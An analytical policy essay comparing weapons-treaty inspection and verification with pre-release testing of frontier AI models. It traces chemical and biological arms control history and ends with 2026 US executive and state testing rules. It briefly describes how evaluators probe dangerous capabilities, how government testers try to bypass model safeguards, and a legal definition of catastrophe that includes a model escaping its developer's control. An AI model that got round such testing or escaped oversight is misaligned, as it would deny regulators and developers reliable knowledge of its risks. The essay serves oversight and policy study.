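# Inspection and verification for pre-deployment testing of dual-use AI capabilities: what weapons treaties offer

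## What weapons inspectors verify and what pre-release AI tests measure

A pre-deployment test assesses an AI model's dangerous capabilities before the developer releases it to outside users. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Several governments now run such tests too, and some want to make them compulsory. The technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses, and the firms that own it have secrets to protect.

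Arms control has dealt with that combination for decades, in chemical plants and nuclear power stations. In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence that a party is following a rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, applies the term to AI, and its list of things to check includes whether a developer ran specified safety tests and what the results were. How much arms control practice can help with AI depends first on what weapons inspectors check.

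### The treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans its member states from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Members keep the right to make and use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine and a few other permitted purposes. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. Three lists, called Schedules, determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

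The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. Its field force numbers about 100 people, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing in November 2026.

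The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which states signed in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counted only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements: the CWC and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since been abandoned.

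Nuclear verification is older and larger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, member states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's "safeguards", which amount to bookkeeping on nuclear material, backed by measurement, cameras and tamper-proof seals. Uranium and plutonium suit this treatment unusually well because they are fairly rare, they give off radiation, and, as Baker notes, obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

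The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) checked each other's compliance with treaties that limited the numbers or types of their nuclear missiles. For the first of these treaties, each side relied largely on satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspections. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

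### From declaration to response

Treaties that provide for inspectors usually follow the same sequence. The inspected party declares what it holds or does, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site and report the results. Someone else, usually a body of member states, then decides how to respond. In its overview of safeguards, the IAEA accordingly calls its system an early warning mechanism and a trigger for responses by others.

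The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes an uneventful year of declarations and inspections in Britain. The national authority, the government office that deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), gathers data from about 350 organisations a year. It submitted the country's declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025. The OPCW inspected five British sites in 2025. Three of them made discrete organic chemicals, a broad class of carbon compounds outside the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules, and one of these three inspections included sampling and analysis. Sixty-six organisations had declared such production, so these inspections were spot checks. None of the five inspections left an unresolved issue.

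Syria's case differed at almost every stage. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, and declared a stockpile. From 2014, the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. Its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes "numerous gaps, discrepancies, and inconsistencies" over eleven years. In response, member states suspended Syria's rights and privileges under the treaty in 2021.

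The missing weapons turned up only in May 2026, after the Assad government had fallen and its successor had opened sites to inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the cache included rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack. In July the OPCW restored Syria's vote, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The inspectors had been right to doubt Syria's declaration, but they needed a cooperative government to find the weapons.

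### Correct and complete

Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the items it lists are present and as described, and whether it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing that should be listed. To check correctness, they go to the listed location and take measurements. Completeness is much harder to check because inspectors don't know where to look for undeclared items.

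For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. The gap was more in practice than in law, since the states that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement had considered and rejected limiting inspectors to material that a government reported. The agency's governing board later confirmed that inspectors must check that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which states supply more information and open more places to inspectors at short notice.

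The agency's findings still reflect this difference. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. Baker found that the strongest version of nuclear safeguards had no known major failures, while the weaker version before it had repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. That is a good record, though it cannot include programmes that nobody has found.

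*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides AI verification in the same way. One task is to check declared activity, such as whether a model came from the training its developer describes and whether its evaluation results are genuine. The other is to check that nobody is doing unreported work in a known data centre or running a hidden one. A testing law faces the same problem, because a tester can learn a lot about the model a firm hands over without learning anything about a second model the firm did not mention.

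### What testers do with a model

Testers cannot determine what a frontier model can do by examining its internals, so they give it tasks and observe how it performs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many properties of such models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, and that interpretability techniques are not yet good enough for an outsider to verify them.

For example, if the worry is that a model could coach a beginner through work with a dangerous virus, specialists can write questions about problems that come up in the lab, such as why a cell culture died or what to change when a procedure yields too little virus. They choose questions whose answers are hard to look up. Testers ask the model these questions and compare its score with that of trained virologists.

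A cyber test can be closer to a real attack. Testers build a practice network that resembles a small company's, cut it off from the internet and leave known weaknesses in it. They give the model a command line and a goal, such as reaching a particular file, and record how many steps of the attack it completes without help.

Developers run most of these tests themselves. They also bring in outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, under contract or by agreement, and some give government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute access before release. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model as it stands, add safeguards, restrict who can use it or hold it back.

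### Three mismatches

Weapons inspection and pre-release testing differ in what people examine, in what a finding is for and in whom the rule binds.

Weapons inspectors mostly look for substances, quantities or activities, while AI testers estimate an ability. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe this as a shift from "is this substance present?" to "is this capability dangerous?" They contrast sarin, which they say has no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train medical models or cyberweapons. The contrast oversimplifies chemical inspection, because much of what the CWC covers has everyday uses. Even for Schedule 1 chemicals, Britain licensed 11 organisations in 2025 for pharmaceutical, medical or research work. Chemical inspectors therefore have to judge purpose too, but they can base those judgements on physical quantities. For example, a country may hold no more than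 one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, a limit both sides can check by weighing the chemicals.

The CWC contains something a little like a capability test. It defines a plant's production capacity as the amount the plant could make in a year. The preferred figure is the output demonstrated in one or more test runs under conditions set up for maximum quantity. If that isn't available, a theoretical figure based on the plant's design can be used. Both figures describe what the plant could do, regardless of what it has done so far, and AI testers are looking for a similar kind of measure.

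Engineers can calculate a plant's maximum output from its design, but nobody can yet calculate the most a frontier model can do. A model that completes the attack on the practice network has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts, and testers can't calculate how far its result falls below its maximum. That maximum also changes over time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the CWC's procedures from 1997 largely still hold because chemical weapons have changed little, whereas they put the cycle for AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months.

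Inspection findings and AI test results also serve different purposes. Members of the CWC undertake "never under any circumstances" to make or use chemical weapons, so an inspector's findings bear on whether a state has kept that commitment. A frontier model is a lawful product, and a high score on a biology test does not by itself break any rule. Under one rule that Baker and colleagues sketch, developers would have to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to unmanageable risk, the developer would have to address it, and show by further tests that it had done so, before any large-scale release.

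Someone then has to decide how much risk is unmanageable. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification, because one can prove that a model scores below a threshold without knowing whether the threshold is set at the right level. For chemicals, the treaty's negotiators set most of the thresholds in advance.

The CWC's closest equivalent to a release decision is in its rules on former weapons plants. A state that wants to use one for peaceful production must ask permission, and the conference of member states decides whether to grant it and on what conditions. The treaty reserves this for "exceptional cases of compelling need". A release regime would face such a decision with every major model, each time with a firm waiting to sell it. Part of the job does resemble treaty work, and inspection methods should suit it fairly well. Inspectors would check whether a firm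 ran the required test on the same model it later released, which is a compliance question with a yes-or-no answer.

Treaties bind states and a testing law binds firms, but the CWC also reaches firms through national law. It obliges each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids to states, to back this with criminal law, and to set up a national authority. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information and to let OPCW inspectors in. A British chemical firm that fills in its annual declaration is therefore obeying domestic law, and an AI developer under a testing law would be in much the same position.

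The main distinction is between a domestic testing law and an agreement between states. Under a domestic law, the government has authority over the firm and can demand documents, enter premises and impose penalties, within the powers its legislature has granted. Under an agreement between states, the inspected party may be a government determined to hide something, and no court or police force has authority over it. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking for this harder case, ranging from security features built into AI chips to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. They say many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

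A national regulator can begin with much less. But its authority stops at the border, which affects what legislators will agree to at home. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China were retreating from more ambitious rules on large-scale AI because each country feared falling behind the other.

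## Why chemical plants are inspected and biological laboratories are not

Although chemical and biological weapons are both made from things that also have ordinary uses, inspectors have a right to enter chemical plants but not biological laboratories. Governments tried for six years to negotiate a similar right for biology and stopped in 2001. If the talks failed partly because of the technology, and not only because of the politics of the time, AI inspections may face the same obstacle.

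### Access that reassures and exposes

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, when arms races are expensive and both sides could usually do better with limits. The standard explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, but that inspectors who can see whether a military base holds banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

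They set this out as a model of two states. One could arm in secret, at a cost *k* and with a chance λ of succeeding in any given period. The other detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded with probability τ, which rises if the first state admits inspectors. The state that is tempted to arm will keep to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is the extra value the deal creates for the two sides to share, *W* is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ is a discount on future gains. The left side is the largest reward the state could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is its gain from cheating. Together they set a minimum for τ, and Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

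There is also a limit to how much access a state can safely give inspectors. Past that limit, the inspecting state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping its word. A deal with inspections is possible only if inspectors can detect cheating reliably enough without exceeding the limit. If they need access that gives them a 70% chance of catching a cheat, and the inspected state can safely allow only enough for 40%, no agreement will work, even if both states want one.

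In the model, the only obstacle to a deal is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is arming. If they learned nothing else, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made it look as though Iraq was still hiding weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war.

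How badly the two requirements clash depends partly on the weapon, because inspectors need to look more closely for something small, quick to make or similar to a civilian product. It also depends on what else is on the site, because a close look can expose unrelated secrets kept nearby.

### Two properties of a technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use these two conditions to explain which technologies states have managed to control. One, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, given how it looks, how it is made and deployed, and how fast it could be converted. The other, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspection riskier for the inspected state, because an inspector may see more that has nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe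 classified 24 technologies by both conditions and compared the results with the history of arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: limits agreed | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: limits agreed, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: limits agreed, with inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970, biotechnology from 1953: almost no agreements |

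They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Inspectors there need to look closely, and states can't afford to let them.

A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans could now tell them apart by satellite, so they dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides signed limits on missiles.

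The scheme explains less about the contrast between chemistry and biology than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as belonging to specialised military units with narrow missions and having civilian counterparts throughout the economy, so the two look much alike on integration. The Biological Weapons Convention is also an awkward case for the theory because it is a treaty in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe reasonably count it in their favour because nobody can verify it properly, but it does show that states will sometimes ban what they cannot check. Most of the contrast between the two treaties probably comes from what an inspector can measure.

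### Tonnes and vials

An army needs chemical agents in bulk. Making them takes large amounts of particular starting materials, which the treaty's Schedules list, and production leaves residues that a laboratory can identify. An inspector can therefore compare deliveries, stocks and output with a plant's declaration and take a sample if the figures look odd.

The chemical industry also helped write the rules. Vaynman and Volpe note that it pressed for limits on inspection to protect its trade secrets, and the Washington think tank CSIS later described American chemical firms as a valuable partner in working out the monitoring procedures. Such cooperation is now routine in the United States, where officials from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security help firms prepare after they are notified of an inspection and escort the inspectors on site, according to the bureau's *Lessons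 learned from industry inspections*.

An inspector has much less to count in a biological laboratory than in a chemical plant. A laboratory can destroy its stock of a bacterium before a visit and grow a new one from a single vial afterwards. Possessing an organism proves little, because a vaccine maker may need the same one as a weapons maker. The equipment can also have several uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, by critics of inspection at the Cato Institute, concluded that the line between medical and weapons research depends on intent.

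Trade secrets are also more concentrated in biological laboratories than in chemical plants, and an inspector's swab could carry a valuable bacterial strain out of the building. A US bill of 1999, quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention* (Woollett, 2016), warned that a single strain can represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

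### Visits to Russia, and back

Governments tried biological inspection before anyone wrote a protocol for it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a large secret weapons programme run partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit.

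The visitors toured four institutes in January 1991. At one, officials closed off the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that aerosol test chambers were agricultural equipment and that milling machines were for grinding salt. Without Pasechnik's account, the visitors would have had little basis for rejecting such explanations.

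In September 1992 the US, UK and Russian governments formalised the visits in a joint statement. Russia declared that it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. It accepted visits to non-military sites, and the three governments set up joint work on further measures. British and American experts had visited five such sites by January 1994, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament. They found large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers and space for weapon-filling lines. These findings supported Western intelligence about the Soviet programme, but none of them was conclusive proof.

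The arrangement broke down over Russia's military biological sites, which Russia never opened and where the American and British governments thought the core of the programme lay. Russia also defined sites so narrowly that visitors had to give up a visit elsewhere to enter a suspicious building next door. It insisted on reciprocity, which drew attention away from its own record. Hansard lists only two meetings of the joint working group, both in 1994. Western leaders had other business with Moscow, and a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 went unanswered.

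Reciprocal visits had a lasting effect in the United States. In February 1994 Russian experts visited two Pfizer sites. The company was so worried about its secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The visits probably exposed little of commercial value, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. A month later Evans Medical in Liverpool comfortably handled a visit by a Russian team, with government advisers there to support the company.

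### Six years on a protocol

While the visits went on, BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. VEREX's *Report* (1993) assessed 21 measures, from satellite surveillance and the monitoring of scientific publications to interviews, sampling and medical examinations. The experts agreed that no single measure could show whether a state was breaking the treaty. Some combinations might do better, such as declarations that inspectors could check on site. Many measures would also need agreed lists of organisms and quantities, which the experts thought would be difficult to draw up.

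The group also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. These reports are useful evidence against the industry's main fear, but they cover only two trials, both at willing sites. They also do not establish whether the same access would have exposed a plant with something to hide.

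Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. The mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, called for measures that were reliable and "as non-intrusive as possible", so the negotiators faced Coe and Vaynman's two requirements from the start. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text, as Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. Under this text, states would declare relevant facilities, and a small permanent organisation would visit some of them and investigate suspected violations. The purpose, according to the CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), was to deter secret programmes by making governments less sure that they could hide them.

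The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, told the other delegations that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He argued that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" and said his government would not support the text even with changes. According to Kellerhals (2001), a State Department official added that the protocol would endanger both biodefence research and the export controls that supplier countries coordinate. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, recalled that few governments had expected the United States to reject the negotiations as well as the draft.

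Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision to reject the protocol a "huge mistake" based on illogical assessments. Two weeks before the rejection, Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, set out the state of the talks at a congressional hearing. At the same hearing, the former US ambassador James Leonard argued that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still make the United States safer.

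Much of this disagreement was about the standard of proof. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had told the same hearing that the protocol could help to certify neither compliance nor violation, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol* (2001). Supporters could accept much of his argument and still want the protocol, because a deterrent only has to make cheating riskier. Daley recalls a similar dispute in 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how many tests might go unnoticed, but the number of inspections also depended on how much doubt each government would accept.

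The visits to Russia partly support each side. Experts with a defector's inside knowledge saw things that didn't fit the official explanations, so on-site visits can be more than a formality. But even these experts couldn't prove a violation, and inspectors working from a state's own declaration would usually know less. The trial inspections suggest that the argument about business secrets was weaker. It had influence because the United States could not inspect plants in Russia or Iran without opening its own, a principle that NTI, a security think tank in Washington, calls the "golden rule" of multilateral arms control.

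Technology only partly explains the failure. NTI also records that several developing countries demanded easier access to biotechnology in return for accepting inspections, so the talks might have stalled even without the American decision. The negotiators also worked by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) points out that they could otherwise have continued without the United States, as some delegates wanted.

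### Reports without inspectors

The BWC's remaining measures are largely voluntary. Members exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories, their defence programmes and any past weapons work, but no inspectorate checks these reports. One form covers only research and development since 1946, which is too little information to judge how large an old weapons programme was or whether it has ended.

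Some members have tried to supplement the reports with other measures. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) describes the peer reviews France proposed in 2011, in which one country invites others to examine its documents or tour a facility. Germany opened its main military medical biodefence site to other members in 2016, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Increasing transparency in biodefence*. A host can reassure other members this way, but it picks the site and the terms, and a government with a secret programme can decline to take part.

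Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates at the August 2026 session were still arguing over whether any future verification arrangements could be legally binding, a point on which the United States raised questions. By the end of the session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, including almost all of the passages on what verification talks might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

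That percentage overstates the progress. Each agreed paragraph lapses if the report as a whole fails, and success would bring two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation, and further talks on verification, but no inspectors. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The last session under the mandate is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026), so its outcome was unknown as of 5 December.

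### Where AI models fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same dead zone as biotechnology. Any sign that a system has a military purpose is likely to be hidden in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. And because AI will be used throughout both the armed forces and civilian industry, states will fear that even a limited inspection could reveal unrelated information.

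AI models resemble biological agents in further ways. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy to another machine, much as a technician can regrow a culture from a vial. Like a valuable bacterial strain, those files hold much of the firm's investment in a form that a thief could take. The same model may help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen, so intent again separates legitimate use from misuse.

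Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases the opposite case on how firms produce models. Training a frontier model takes enormous, visible and expensive data centres, and Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each controlled dual-use good in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Frontier training therefore looks far more like enriching uranium than like growing bacteria. Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending on ever more computing power, and he acknowledged that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken his argument.

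Daley, writing two years later about a possible deal between the United States and China to monitor large training runs, puts AI between the two. Outsiders can find a computing cluster because it is a physical installation that needs power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. Records of how a firm used its chips may also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, and as analysis improves, a rival may learn more from stored records in five years than it can today. He also notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation while in use, with no new training run to detect.

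Daley's remedy follows from Coe and Vaynman's result. If monitors could separate the evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected party could verify that separation, much of the trade-off would disappear. Daley admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

Testing an AI model before release differs from inspecting a biological laboratory because a tester who has the model doesn't need to know what its developer intends. The tester can give the model tasks and find out, at least roughly, what it can do. An inspector in a vaccine plant has no comparable test, because the organism in the tank may be the same one a legitimate producer would use.

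AI testing also differs in who inspects. In Coe and Vaynman's model, openness is dangerous because the other side may use what it learns in a war or an arms race. A government that tests a domestic firm's AI model is not normally the firm's rival, so the firm mainly has to worry about leaks to competitors and foreign spies. Pfizer's reaction in 1994 shows that such worries can be politically powerful even when little leaks out, although its visitors came from a foreign government with its own weapons programme.

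Biological weapons control is still the better guide to AI models that a developer doesn't declare. These models are easy to copy and hard to tell from permitted ones, and a regulator who suspects that one exists may still need a tip from an insider, as the British and Americans did with Biopreparat. Chemical inspection is a closer comparison for models that a firm hands over, because the tester has something definite to examine.

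For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession, but they concede that states could then respond only after the damage. Regulating the release of AI models could avoid part of this problem, because release is visible and comes before most outside users can do harm. Belfield proposes that regulators should eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a release. Such a rule would still miss a model that a firm uses only internally or that someone steals before the tests begin.

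## What governments can require of AI developers today

As of December 2026, no US law requires developers to give outside testers access to a model before releasing it. Federal officials test unreleased models only by agreement with developers, and state laws mainly require developers to publish what they have done themselves. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a firm that refuses. China requires an assessment before a chatbot opens to the public, mostly to control its content.

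### The June order, clause by clause

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Section 3, on pre-release testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a benchmark and a voluntary framework.

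Clause (a) covers the benchmark, a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold is also secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so a developer can't tell from public documents whether its model is covered. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model that could coach someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

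Under clause (b), the framework lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model, and help it choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. That release may come well before the public launch. The order sets no minimum period of access and no pass mark, and it doesn't require officials to write a report when the access ends.

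The same clause makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the content of those requirements to the framework. Under Section 5, the order gives nobody a right to enforce against the government, so a firm whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

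Under clause (c), the section cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer may therefore decline to take part, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. In arms control terms, the developer chooses whether to make a declaration.

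### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which the White House chose not to publish. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. There is no sign that it has been released since.

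The framework's contents are known only from unnamed people briefed at the August meetings, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who has had access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. This makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to act on them.

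If this account is right, the framework excludes open models, whose files anyone can download, but the order does not. The exclusion is strange because testing before release matters more for open models. A developer can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a problem after launch, but it cannot recall files that people have already copied.

### How voluntary the scheme is

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and was not required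 to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for and addressing security risks, according to DW.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. It released the model more widely on 9 July, after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, concludes from the two episodes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

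The episodes show that the government has leverage over releases, but this falls short of a system of compulsory testing. Commerce acted under export law after Anthropic had released its models, and an export licence requirement does not itself involve any test. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have agreed to a limited launch without Anthropic's example. Still, a developer deciding whether to submit its next model now has to consider more than clause (c). Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly that one administration can decide such cases in secret, with no published standard and no clear route to a court.

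### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, was testing models before the June order. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after public release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. CAISI staff get access to proprietary models and try to bypass their safeguards. Earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies then fixed, which helps explain why developers agree to the testing.

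The June order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role, through NIST's director, and makes the NSA responsible for the designation. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how the two bodies divide the work.

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 but gave it no legal power to demand access to a model. Like CAISI, it relies on developers' consent. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published reports on both. A developer that refused would lose a free test by experts but would face no penalty.

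### Disclosure laws in three states

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

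By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but a firm that barely uses them could presumably write a short description. A developer can share an unreleased model for evaluation without triggering the publication duty, because the law does not count that as deployment.

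Senate Bill 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they write, so a firm that promises a biology test and then skips it has broken the law. The bill does not prescribe any particular test or set a capability threshold, and a firm that never promised a biology test can probably skip it legally. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

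Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which a rule that applied only at release would not cover.

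*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and then empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The verification part is much less developed so far. The law gives no state office the right to run a developer's model, and Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need a stronger system of evaluation.

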